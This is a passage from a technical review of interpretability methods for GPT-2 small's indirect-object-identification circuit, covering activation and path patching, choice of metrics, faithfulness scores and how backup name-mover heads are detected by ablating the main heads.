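K is the largest curvature of the later computation in the region between the four runs, that is, how quickly its slope can change there. If more similar prompts halve both distances, the bound falls to a quarter. The head's own effect falls only to about half, because for small changes it is roughly proportional to ‖h − h′‖ alone. Similar prompts therefore make the interaction small relative to the effects, and the two rankings converge.

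The bound is only an upper limit, so the interaction can be large when the prompts are distant, but it doesn't have to be. When the prompts are similar, agreement between noising and denoising is weak evidence that heads work independently, because switching prompts may not change the model's activations enough for the dependence to appear.

Swapping the names hides the induction heads. One of them, L5H5, has the second-largest noising effect of all 144 heads with ABC prompts, but with swapped names all four induction heads drop out of the top 26, the number of heads in the published circuit. A sentence with swapped names still has a repeated name, so a head that signals repetition produces much the same output on both prompts, and replacing one output with the other changes little. ABC prompts have no repeated name, so the replacement removes the signal. Even with ABC prompts, noising L5H5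 lowers the logit difference by 1.08, but restoring it alone (denoising) raises the difference by only 0.02, which ranks 19th among the 144 heads.

Some researchers corrupt the input with random noise instead of writing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda found that adding noise to the vector for the second "John" disrupts the heads themselves. On normal prompts, the name movers give an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. With noise, they gave 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the first "John". Restoring the S-Inhibition heads' output at END brought the normalised logit difference back to 1.04 (1 is full recovery) after name replacement, but only to 0.49 after noise. The duplicate token head L0H10 appeared to harm the task under noise but not under name replacement. Zhang and Nanda suggest that noise takes the model outside the range it was trained on, though they call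 their evidence tentative.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes when searching for heads, because they help identify what each head tracks, and broad changes, such as ABC prompts, when testing a finished circuit. When testing for redundancy, running the four-run test with more than one corruption is useful because two heads may substitute for each other in carrying a name's identity but not its position.

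### Logit difference, probability and divergence

Heads add to the residual stream, and apart from the final normalisation, the logit difference is a linear function of that stream. A head that adds 1 to the logit difference therefore adds 1 whatever the other heads contribute, as long as no later component's output depends on it. Effects on probability don't add up in this way. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

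This can make additive heads look redundant or jointly necessary. Suppose that heads A and B each add 2.5 to the logit of "Mary" without interacting, and nothing else changes.

| Probability of "Mary" | Both intact | One removed | Both removed | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model starts confident | 0.993 | 0.924 | 0.500 | +0.36 |
| Model starts at even odds | 0.500 | 0.076 | 0.007 | −0.36 |

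GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 49% on IOI, so the second row is closer to the real case. Using probability as the measure there would tend to make independent heads look jointly necessary. Log probability avoids the compression near zero but flattens as the probability approaches 1.

Probability can also miss heads that work against the answer. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the original answer had an average probability of 0.03 on the corrupted prompt. Restoring a harmful head could therefore lower it by at most 0.03, and the detection threshold was a drop of about 0.027. L11H10, a negative name mover, lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names instead, the starting probability was 0.0005, and neither negative name mover was detected. Both heads were detected in both experiments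 using the logit difference, because it can fall below zero.

The logit difference can also mislead when denoising with swapped names. The corrupted prompt is itself an IOI sentence with the opposite answer, so the score for the original answer starts at about −3.56. A patch that only damages the model, halving its preference for the corrupted prompt's answer, raises the score to −1.78. This looks like a quarter of the recovery to +3.56, although the patch has restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two names' logits separately to see which one moved. ABC prompts largely avoid the problem because they contain neither original name, so the score should start near zero.

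The KL divergence registers any departure from the model's normal behaviour, and it detected both negative name movers in Zhang and Nanda's name-replacement experiment. But it also counts changes in the probabilities of words other than the two names, which hold about half of the model's probability on IOI. Removing a head raises the divergence whether the head was helping or harming, so the divergence can't show which kind of head a pair contains. It is therefore a poor choice as the only measure in a redundancy test.

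Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the measures disagree. If a cross-interaction is positive or negative in probability but near zero in logit difference, it is probably an artifact of the measure.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much such details can matter for a whole circuit. Wang and colleagues had removed everything outside their circuit and found that it kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit again and varied one setting at a time:

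- Removing connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. With the positions specified as in the original circuit, the median was well over 100%.
- Replacing averages with resampled outputs lowered the score, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Removing heads at every token position, including those where the circuit uses them, lowered it too.
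- Averaging over more ABC prompts steadily raised it.
- The score was higher for one order of the two names than for the other.

The result also depended on whether Miller and colleagues averaged the scores before or after dividing the circuit's score by the full model's. Suppose the full model scores 4.0 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit scores 3.0 and 0.5. Dividing the average scores gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. On real prompts, they found individual values in the tens of thousands of percent, which happens when the full model's score is close to zero. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They also compared seven published circuit studies and found that no two had used the same settings.

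Miller and colleagues argue that the replacement value partly defines the task, which is a stronger claim than that the scores are noisy. They show this with a small compiled model that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resampling preserves that information, so the model needs the connection only under zero ablation, which destroys it. Earlier researchers had graded three circuit-finding methods against the correct circuit for zero ablation, even though the methods used or approximated resampling. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and graded all three against the correct circuit for resampling, which each method recovered perfectly.

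Vaidyanathan and colleagues have since offered a partial explanation of why these scores are so sensitive. A faithfulness test noises everything outside the circuit, so its result includes the cross-interactions among all the removed components. Those interactions depend on how far the replacement moves each component, which changes with the prompts and the type of ablation. Ahmad and colleagues make a related point when they describe every ablation as a dose.

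### What a claim of redundancy must state

A claim that two heads are redundant or jointly necessary should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the four runs:

- the normal and corrupted prompts, and which facts about the sentence differ between them
- the replacement value and, for an average, the prompts behind it, their number, and any separation by template or position
- whether the run without both heads uses the same replacement values as the single removals
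- the token positions affected, and whether the removal covers the head's whole output or only some of its connections
- the direction, noising or denoising
- the measure, its value in each of the four runs, and the order of any averaging and division
- the spread of the cross-interaction across prompts, as well as its mean

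## Finding the heads in a layer that matter

For most behaviours, only a few of a layer's twelve heads contribute, so investigators start by scoring all twelve. Three kinds of score are common, and they can rank the same heads very differently because they measure a head's effect through different routes to the output.

### Three scores for one head

Direct logit attribution is the cheapest, since a single run scores every head. At END the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector u for each token in the vocabulary. The stream is a sum, so each head's share of the logit difference can be calculated separately:

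contribution(head) = (u_Mary − u_John) · (head's output at END) / σ

Here σ is the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream in that run. The formula leaves out the normalisation's other steps, which are linear. If σ is held fixed, the contributions of the heads, the MLPs and the embeddings, plus a constant, add up to the logit difference. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that computes these contributions and reports how far their sum is from the true logit difference.

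Single-head ablation replaces a head's output and lets all later components respond to the change. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced to find the IOI circuit, changes only what the head sends to chosen receivers. If the receiver is the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits, every other head keeps its original output.

| Score | Later heads | Later MLPs | What it measures |
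|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Ignored | Ignored | Direct effect, compared with a head that writes nothing |
| Path patching to the logits | Frozen | Recomputed | Direct effect, including routes through MLPs, compared with the corrupted prompt |
| Single-head ablation | Recomputed | Recomputed | Total effect, compared with the replacement value |

A head's total effect is its direct effect plus any effect that passes through later components. Papers define the direct effect differently. *Successor Heads* (2023) measures it by swapping the head's output for its replacement at the very end of the model, which excludes routes through later MLPs. Wang and colleagues count those routes as part of the direct effect.

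Layer 11 is useful for checking an implementation. No heads come after it, so path patching to the logits and ablation at END must give the same number for each of its heads if both use the same replacement value.

### Why the scores disagree

A head can matter a great deal without writing anything useful directly to the logits. With ABC prompts, L5H5 has the second-largest total effect of the 144 heads (see the previous section), but Wang and colleagues found large direct effects only in the final layers. L5H5 affects the logits by supplying input to the S-Inhibition heads, so a search that used only direct effects would miss it.

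The name movers show the opposite pattern, with large direct effects but almost no total effect as a group. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced all three with their average outputs, the logit difference rose slightly from 3.484 to 3.520, even though these heads had the strongest positive effects in the same study.

Another weakness of direct logit attribution is that it assumes whatever a head writes stays in the residual stream until the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear exception in a four-layer model. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 write the opposite of what L0H2 wrote, together removing about 91% of its output. Attribution still assigns L0H2 its original contribution and the later heads an opposing one, although the two largely cancel.

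Janiak and colleagues also built prompts on which the attribution is wrong. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model prefers "bottom" to "top", and L0H2 appears to contribute to that preference. But when they gave L0H2 unrelated text as input, its apparent contribution stayed the same, so the head was not using the sentence. Path patching avoids this mistake because it compares two prompts, so a contribution that is the same on both cancels out. It can still overstate the contribution of a head whose output depends on the prompt, because it freezes any later head that would normally erase that output.

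In bigger models too, removing heads with large attributions doesn't always do damage. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) studies heads that find an answer inside a longer text. Removing the heads that drew their contribution to the answer's logit from the relevant passage quickly ruined the answers. Another group of heads contributed just as much to the logit, but mostly from other parts of the text, and removing them did no more harm than removing random heads.

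In GPT-2 small, the two measures of direct effect often agree. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compares projection onto the vocabulary with path patching, and for neurons in the layer 10 MLP the results differ only in magnitude. Patching has the advantage of measuring the effect in ordinary logit units, because both sets of logits have passed through the final normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues note that attribution becomes less dependable further from the output, and suggest this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers. Attribution is a reasonable quick screen for layers 9 to 11, but it works poorly for layer 5.

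### Path patching, run by run

Take L9H9 as the sender. For each pair of prompts, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the ABC prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run it on the normal prompt and store every head's output again. The logit difference in this run is the baseline.
3. Run it on the normal prompt a second time. Give L9H9 its output from run 1 and hold every other head at its output from run 2. Recompute the MLPs and normalisations, and record the input that reaches the receivers.
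4. Run it on the normal prompt once more, overwriting the receivers' input with the recorded one and computing everything else as usual.

The effect of the path is the logit difference in run 4 compared with run 2.

| Component | In run 3 | In run 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Output from the ABC prompt | Computed normally |
| Other heads | Frozen at their normal outputs | Computed normally, so those after a receiver can respond |
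| MLPs and normalisations | Recomputed | Recomputed |
| Receivers' input | Recorded | Overwritten with the recording |

A receiver can be the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of a head. If it is a head's query, for example, that head's output is frozen in run 3 like the others, so the investigator records the query the head would have used. In run 4, the changed query takes effect. The procedure therefore isolates the direct route from sender to receiver, but includes the effects of every route from the receiver to the logits.

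When the receiver is the final residual stream, run 4 would only repeat the last normalisation and the unembedding, so the logits can be taken from run 3. Without run 4, one layer takes 14 runs per pair of prompts (two to store outputs and one for each head), and the whole model takes 146. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs. Gradient-based approximations need only two forward passes and one backward pass, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

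Wang and colleagues count a route as direct if it passes through no other head, so they recompute the MLPs and include routes such as the one from L9H9 through the layer 10 MLP to the logits. The library of Bayat Makou and colleagues does the same by default, but it can freeze the MLPs instead, which leaves only the route through the residual stream.

The choice of which components to freeze matters for redundancy, because redundancy between heads in the same layer depends on how later components respond. Freezing the later heads and the MLPs removes all of those responses except the final normalisation, so the effects of two heads in one layer nearly add up, whether or not they do in the intact model. If the MLPs are recomputed but the later heads stay frozen, patching L9H6 and L9H9 together still would not reveal a backup head in layer 10. Path patching to the logits is therefore good for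 finding heads, but the four-run test for redundancy needs ordinary ablation, in which later heads can respond.

### Backwards from the logits

Wang and colleagues started at the output, using each of the 144 heads in turn as sender and the final residual stream at END as receiver. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect:

| Layer | Logit difference falls when patched | Logit difference rises when patched |
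|---|---|---|
| 9 | L9H6, L9H9 | none |
| 10 | L10H0 | L10H7 |
| 11 | none | L11H10 |

Patching three of the heads lowers the score, so they normally raise it. Wang and colleagues called these name movers, and called the other two, which normally lower the score, negative name movers. They plotted the size of each head's effect and described all five as large, but they gave no numbers for individual heads in the text.

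Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the sweep with their own code and found the same five heads. L9H9 had the strongest positive effect on the answer, followed by L9H6 and L10H0, while L10H7 and L11H10 had the strongest negative effects. They left the MLPs free to respond, as in the original sweep, so their replication doesn't test whether the ranking depends on that choice.

Layer 10 shows why it helps to score heads separately. L10H0 and L10H7 push the answer in opposite directions, so their effects would partly cancel if the whole layer's attention were patched at once, and the layer would look less involved than it is.

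The next step uses the identified name movers as receivers, and patching into their queries leads to the S-Inhibition heads. Each round depends on the one before, so a name mover missed in the first round is also missing from the receivers in the second.

### Testing whether the name movers copy

A large direct effect shows that a head changes the answer, but not how. Wang and colleagues proposed that each name mover attends to the correct name and copies whatever it attends to, and they tested these two claims separately.

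For the first part, they measured attention from END and found that the three heads' average weight on the correct name was 0.59. The weight varies somewhat between heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured 0.812, 0.742 and 0.460 for the three on their own prompts.

Wang and colleagues then compared, over 500 samples, how much a head attended to a name with the projection of its output onto that name's logit direction. The correlation was above 0.81, so the heads tended to write a name more strongly when they attended to it more. Wang and colleagues note that the projections aren't properly scaled because they leave out the final normalisation, but attempts to include it gave similar correlations.

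That result might hold only for the names and positions in IOI sentences, so they also used the weights to test copying directly. They took the residual stream at a name after the first layer's MLP, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, and converted the result into logits. This simulates a head that gives all its attention to that name. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which that name is among the five highest logits. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. In the replication, the figures were between 96% and 100%.

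Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the matrices before testing the two negative name movers. The score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. These heads write the reverse of a copy, so attending to the correct name lowers its logit.

When GPT-2 small was also run on a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat, most of the name movers, backups and negative name movers still acted on the correct next token. The name movers and backups wrote in its direction, and the negative name movers wrote against it. The heads' role therefore isn't limited to sentences about two people and a shop.

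Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that these tests describe a tendency and don't show that a head copied the answer in the original run. The copy score is calculated as if the head attended perfectly to the name, so a head could score 100% and still contribute nothing to a given sentence because it was attending elsewhere. A high copy score therefore doesn't help distinguish a working name mover from an inactive backup.

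### Heads that are silent while a substitute works

All three scores have the same limitation, which the asymmetric pair from the four-run test illustrates. Head A contributes 2.0 of the intact score of 3.0. Head B, in a later layer, contributes nothing until A is removed, then restores 1.4. For simplicity, we assume that the replacement outputs contribute nothing to the score.

| Score | A | B | B after A has been removed |
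|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 2.0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Path patching to the logits | 2.0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Single-head ablation | 0.6 | 0 | 1.4 |

None of the methods detects B while A is working, because B has no effect in that state. More prompts or a better replacement value wouldn't help. The only hint is in A's row of scores, where the direct effect exceeds the total effect by 1.4. Something later in the model must be making up the difference, but the gap doesn't show what it is.

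This is why the first sweep missed the backup name movers. Wang and colleagues found them by removing all three name movers and repeating the same path patching experiment. Heads that previously had only a slight positive effect became the main contributors.

A head can matter even when there is no gap between its direct and total effects. Suppose that two heads in layer 9 feed an OR gate in layer 10 and write nothing to the logits directly. Their direct and total effects are then all zero, so neither head appears to be involved, although both are.

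Testing pairs would find heads whose influence appears only when another head is removed. This is feasible within one layer, where twelve heads form only 66 pairs, but the whole model has 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million trios. To find the heads that carry the IOI answer, He and colleagues tested every head individually and every pair, but for larger sets they tested only the 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads. The shortlist makes the search practical but may leave out heads whose influence is hidden by another.

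### Patching whole sets of paths

Wang and colleagues' procedure changes one sender's route to a group of receivers. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths through a network. They define a hypothesis as a claim that only certain paths matter for a behaviour. To test it, they feed a different input to all the other paths and check whether the output stays the same.

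Feeding different inputs to different paths requires separating them first. Take a small network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. Written out in full, it computes

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. To test the claim that f₁ makes no use of f₀'s output, replace only the x on that path. With r for the normal (reference) input and c for the other (counterfactual) one, the patched network computes

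G_H(r, c) = f₁(f₀(c) + r) + f₀(r) + r

If the claim is right, this equals G(r). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the average distance between the two outputs the unexplained effect. They compare it with the total effect, which is the average distance between G(r) and G(c):

proportion explained = 1 − (unexplained effect / total effect)

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. On that account, an induction head's values and queries depend directly on the tokens, and its keys depend on a previous-token head. Tested separately, the three claims explained 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3% of the effect. Together they explained only 28.2%, because more paths then received the wrong input. Adding paths, including some that carry information from several recent tokens, raised the figure to 73.5%, which suggests that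 the standard account described a real mechanism but left out much of its input.

They gave GPT-2 small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", which the model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. They patched each of the 144 heads with its activity for a different number, then built a hypothesis by adding heads in order of their individual effects. Two heads, L9H1 and L8H8, were enough for 72.8%, and eight heads for 98.0%.

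A figure of 98% shows that the chosen heads are sufficient, not that the list is nearly complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by majority vote among identical components. If five components normally agree, any three settle the outcome, so a hypothesis that names only three fully explains the behaviour. The method would even rank it above the hypothesis that names all five, because it is shorter. They think a more realistic version is likely, in which several related heuristics feed a function that saturates. Ranking heads individually is worse, because changing any one of the five components in the voting example has no effect, so all of them score zero.

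### Pruning heads before patching

Path patching becomes expensive in larger models, because every new set of receivers requires another sweep over the earlier heads. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, reduce the cost by discarding most heads first. Their method, Accelerated Path Patching, begins with an existing pruning algorithm, FLAP, which rates heads by the size of their weights and the statistics of their activations. FLAP tends to discard heads that become active only on a particular task, so they add a contrastive version that compares the normal and corrupted prompts:

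score = |weight| × size of the change in the activation that the weight multiplies

The method keeps any head that either version keeps, then runs an automated form of path patching on those heads. This stage selects a head only if its effect differs from the average by at least a set number of standard deviations. Across four models and five tasks, the method cut computing time by 60% to 93%.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, automated path patching without pruning found 21 heads, which restored 96.95% of the logit difference when all other heads had their corrupted outputs. Pruning first reduced the 144 candidates to 54, which included 19 of the 21 heads. The method with pruning ended with 19 heads, 18 of them from the original 21, and these 19 heads restored 82.47% of the logit difference. Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that the later stage cannot recover a head that pruning has discarded.

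They also say that pruning does not account for how heads interact. For redundant heads, the consequences depend on whether both are active. If both L9H6 and L9H9 respond to the change of names, the contrastive score can keep both, because it is computed from their activations and does not require the answer to get worse when one of them is missing. This makes it safer in this respect than single-head ablation. A backup that barely responds while the name movers are working gets a low score and may be discarded. If it survives, the path patching stage can still drop it because its effect is too small. On IOI, the contrastive version did keep heads of every type in the comparison, along with others that had no known role.

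It also matters whether a discarded head keeps running during patching. If it does, the only error is that the head is missing from the results. If its output is replaced, a backup head may become active, and the investigator could mistake the backup for the head that normally performs the task.

The reported recall of 85.71% (18 of 21) doesn't show how often this happens, because Andersen and colleagues measured it against the circuit that path patching found in the intact model. A backup head that was inactive in that model would be missing from both that circuit and the heads their method found. They also say the method successfully removes "redundant heads", meaning heads the circuit can do without. That includes any head with a working substitute, as long as the substitute hasn't been removed too.

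## Testing for redundancy: the name movers and their backups

Removing L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 together costs GPT-2 small only about 5% of its logit difference, even though these three heads do most to write the answer. An investigator who suspects that other heads cover for them can check in four steps:

1. Remove the whole suspected group in one run.
2. Score every other head again, and compare each score with the one from the intact model.
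3. Remove the heads whose scores grew, once together with the suspected group and once without it. Along with the intact run and the run from step 1, this completes the four-run test.
4. Remove the suspected group again, but freeze the heads that grew at the outputs they had in the intact model. If their response carried the recovery, the score now falls.

Freezing and removing measure different things. Removing a head takes away everything it writes. Freezing it takes away only the change in its output that followed the loss of the group. With S for the removed group and X for the frozen heads,

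recovery carried by X = Y(S) − Y(S, with X frozen)

The table shows why both are useful. It compares three invented models, each with a main head A and one other head.

| The other head | Damage from removing it, A intact | Damage from removing it, A gone | Damage from freezing it, A gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in parallel: always adds 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Fills in: adds nothing until A is gone, then adds 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
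| Spare input: always writes the same, but a later component needs only one of the two heads | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |

The parallel head is not redundant with A, because removing A does not change how much it matters. The other two are redundant with A, each with a cross-interaction of +1.4. Only freezing tells these two apart, because the spare input matters more after A is removed, but its output stays the same.

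A head can respond only to changes in earlier layers, so L9H0 and L9H7 cannot fill in for the name movers, although both are on the published list of backups.

### How the list of eight came about

Wang and colleagues looked for further copies of the name movers because every class of head they had found had several members. When they repeated path patching without the name movers, eight heads outside the existing classes had a direct effect above the 2% threshold. S-Inhibition heads also had positive effects but already formed their own class.

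The threshold applies to a head's effect after the name movers are removed, not to how much that effect has grown. A head that contributes 3% whether or not the name movers are present would therefore pass. This means the rule admits heads that work in parallel with the name movers as well as heads that fill in for them, and it did admit two heads, L9H0 and L9H7, whose output had not changed.

Only four of the eight behave like name movers in the intact model. L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 have similar attention patterns and a similar relation between how much they attend to a name and how strongly they write it. The other four vary:

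- L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and write both names.
- L11H2 attends more to the first "John" and mostly writes "John", the wrong answer.
- L9H7 attends to the second "John". An appendix describes it as writing negatively, while the main text describes one head as copying that name.

Wang and colleagues say they did not investigate this variety thoroughly. They also found that the exact choice of backups made little difference to how the circuit behaved.

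A separate experiment roughly indicates how much the backups contribute. Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone, replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average, and removed name movers and then backups one after another.

| Head removed next | Logit difference after removal | Change |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | 2.62 | |
| L9H9 | 2.26 | −0.36 |
| L10H0 | 1.91 | −0.35 |
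| L9H6 | 2.11 | +0.20 |
| L10H10 | 1.88 | −0.23 |
| L10H6 | 1.65 | −0.23 |
| L10H2 | 1.49 | −0.16 |
| L10H1 | 1.37 | −0.12 |
| L11H2 | 0.95 | −0.42 |
| L9H7 | 0.81 | −0.14 |

Removing the three name movers lowered the score by 0.51 in total, and then removing the six backups lowered it by a further 1.30. Among the backups, the largest drop came from removing L11H2, which normally favours the wrong name. Removing L9H6 raised the score, although it is one of the three heads that write the correct name most strongly. These figures depend on the order of removal. No run removed the backups while keeping the name movers, so the sequence cannot show how much of the 1.30 the backups would have contributed with the name movers present.

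### Scoring a head by how much it grows

Zhiren Gong and colleagues proposed a score that makes the missing comparison for every head. Their paper, *Conditional Co-Ablation*, compares the effect of removing a head from the intact model with the effect of removing it once a chosen group S is gone. Let z stand for the logits of all 50,257 tokens at END, with the removed heads in brackets. For a candidate head u,

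effect(u) = z(∅) − z(u)

effect(u given S) = z(S) − z(S, u)

growth(u) = size[effect(u given S)] − size[effect(u)]

Each effect is a list of 50,257 logit changes, so the method needs a way to turn the list v into one number:

size[v] = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²,  where v̄ = Σ pᵢ vᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the intact model gives to token i. The size is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by these probabilities. Subtracting v̄ removes any shift common to all the logits, which would not affect the probabilities. For small changes, the size is about twice the KL divergence.

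A parallel head gets a growth score near zero, however important it is, because its effect is the same in both states. A head that fills in gets a positive score. The investigator has to supply the group S but does not need to know the right answer to any prompt, because the size of an effect is measured over the whole output.

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are undetectable without the removal. In their example, a switch q equals 1 when the group is present and 0 when it is gone, and the backup b has activation a. The logits are

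z = base + [q + (1 − q) × a] × w

where w is the direction that favours the right answer. With q = 1, the term containing a vanishes. Removing b then changes nothing, and the gradient of the output with respect to b is also zero, so methods that estimate effects from gradients fail as well. With q = 0, b supplies all of w. A head that is connected to nothing would have the same activation, gradient and removal effect in the intact model.

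The score also includes interactions that testing pairs of heads would miss. With three name movers, the change in a candidate's effect is the sum of seven interaction terms: three between the candidate and one name mover, three between the candidate and two name movers, and one among all four heads. Removing the three name movers together measures this sum. Besides the intact run, scoring 141 candidates takes 283 runs over the prompts. Measuring only the three pair terms for each candidate takes 567 and leaves out the other four terms.

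### How well growth recovers the list

Gong and colleagues tested the score on IOI by supplying the three name movers as S and checking where the eight published backups ranked among the other 141 heads. They used 96 prompts from one template, set the outputs of removed heads to zero, and repeated everything with four sets of prompts. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5.

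| Score | Needs the name movers removed? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | No | 0.603 |
| Best gradient estimate in the intact model | No | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head once the name movers are gone | Yes | 0.758 |
| Sum of the three pair terms | Yes | 0.927 |
| Growth | Yes | 0.941 |
| Change in direct contribution to the logit difference | Yes | 0.971 |

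Most of the improvement comes from subtracting each head's effect in the intact model. Using only the effects in the model without its name movers gives 0.758, because heads that were already important still rank highly. The subtraction also improves gradient estimates. The best of these scored 0.665 in the intact model, 0.779 with the name movers removed, and 0.938 using the difference between the two estimates.

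An AUC of 0.941 makes the ranking look better than it is in practice. The list leaves out 133 heads, so on average about eight of them rank above each backup. Only four of the eight backups were in the top eight, and six were in the top 20. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them worked better, with an AUC of 0.984 and all eight backups in the top 20. Gong and colleagues kept the subtraction partly because a ratio becomes unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

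The last row of the table points to a problem with the test. Wang and colleagues compiled the list of backups from direct effects after removing the name movers, so a score based on the same removal has an advantage. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing any heads. They selected heads that attend to the correct name and whose weights copy names. The three with the largest direct contributions were the published name movers, and five with much weaker contributions became the new backups. Three of these five were on the original list, and the other two were L11H1 and L11H6. On the new list, growth scored 0.983 and removal from the intact model scored 0.444.

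That exercise also shows that likely backups can be found in an intact model if one knows what the main heads do. Ranking heads by their attention to the correct name gave an AUC of 0.96 on the original list, and ranking them by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers gave 0.93. Both AUCs are high in large part because the rankings favour late layers, where all eight backups are. Among the heads of layers 9 to 11 alone, they fell to 0.79 and 0.78, while the AUC for growth stayed at 0.91.

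### Removing the wrong heads

A high growth score might mean only that a damaged model relies more on whatever heads are left. To test this, Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random trios of heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage from removing them, the size of the change in the output, and their average layer. Removing these trios instead of the name movers lowered the AUC to 0.40, which means backups ranked slightly lower than other heads. The backups' growth therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much the removal damages the model.

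Removing the S-Inhibition heads instead gave an AUC of 0.69, and removing the induction heads gave 0.36, although removing either group did more than four times as much damage as removing the name movers. Adding unrelated heads to the three name movers also lowered the AUC, to 0.92 with one and 0.74 with four. Leaving out name movers did less harm, since supplying only one still gave 0.94.

The result held under other changes to the set-up. Replacing heads with their average output raised the AUC to 0.974, and resampling gave 0.961. Two other sentence templates gave 0.93 and 0.92. All of this evidence comes from one group of eight heads in one model, because no other circuit has a published list of backups to compare with.

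### Removing the heads that grew

For the joint removal, Gong and colleagues used the published backups rather than their own top eight. The scores below form a four-run test that treats each group of heads as a single head. They calculated the damage from each removal using the logit difference, and subtracting that damage gives the score after the removal.

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Damage | Sum of damages from single removals |
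|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.57 | | |
| Three name movers | 2.29 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Eight backups | 2.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All eleven | 1.27 | 1.30 | 0.67 |

Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the eleven single removals added together. For a random set of the same size, the joint damage was roughly equal to the sum. The cross-interaction between the name movers and their backups is the joint damage minus the damage from removing each group alone, or 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. If the groups were perfect substitutes, it would equal the joint damage, 1.30, so they are largely but not completely redundant.

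Removing the name movers does 0.28 damage when the backups are present and 1.00 when the backups are absent. Testing the name movers only against one another would have shown nothing unusual, because removing them together did about as much damage as the sum of removing each one alone. The backups masked the loss in all of those runs.

With all eleven heads removed, the model kept about half of its logit difference and gave the correct name the higher logit on 71% of prompts. Some of the information about the correct name must therefore reach the output through other parts of the model.

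Direct logit attribution shows how the contributions shifted when the name movers were gone:

| Source | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |

After the name movers were removed, the backups tripled their contribution, but the other heads together made up just as much of the loss, mostly by no longer working against the answer. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that both negative name movers lower the score less after the removal, and that L10H7 begins to raise it. The eight backups therefore account for only about half of the recovery.

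The change was also gradual. Gong and colleagues measured how much the logit difference fell when they removed a backup. The average fall was 0.046 in the intact model, and 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 after they had removed one, two and all three name movers. The fall also grew steadily when they scaled down the name movers' outputs by degrees. The backups as a group thus always contribute something, even in the intact model. L10H6, for example, already gives 0.29 of its attention to the correct name there and adds 0.07 to the logit difference directly. Its direct contribution rises to 0.21 when the name movers are removed.

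### Freezing them instead

Gong and colleagues tested whether the recovery depends on these responses by removing the name movers and freezing various sets of eight heads at their outputs from the intact model at the END position.

| Frozen heads | Fall in logit difference | Number on the published list |
|---|---|---|
| The eight published backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Top eight by growth | 0.90 | 4 |
| Top eight by effect after the removal | 0.03 | 1 |
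| Eight random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |
| Top eight by the best intact gradient estimate | 1.36 | 0 |
| Top eight by similarity of output size to the name movers | 1.97 | 3 |

The fall of 0.90 shows that the heads with the most growth carry part of the recovery. The random sets varied so much, with a standard deviation of 0.37, that some of them must have included a head that mattered. Freezing the eight published backups caused a smaller fall, and two of them, L9H0 and L9H7, could not have contributed to it because freezing them does not change their output.

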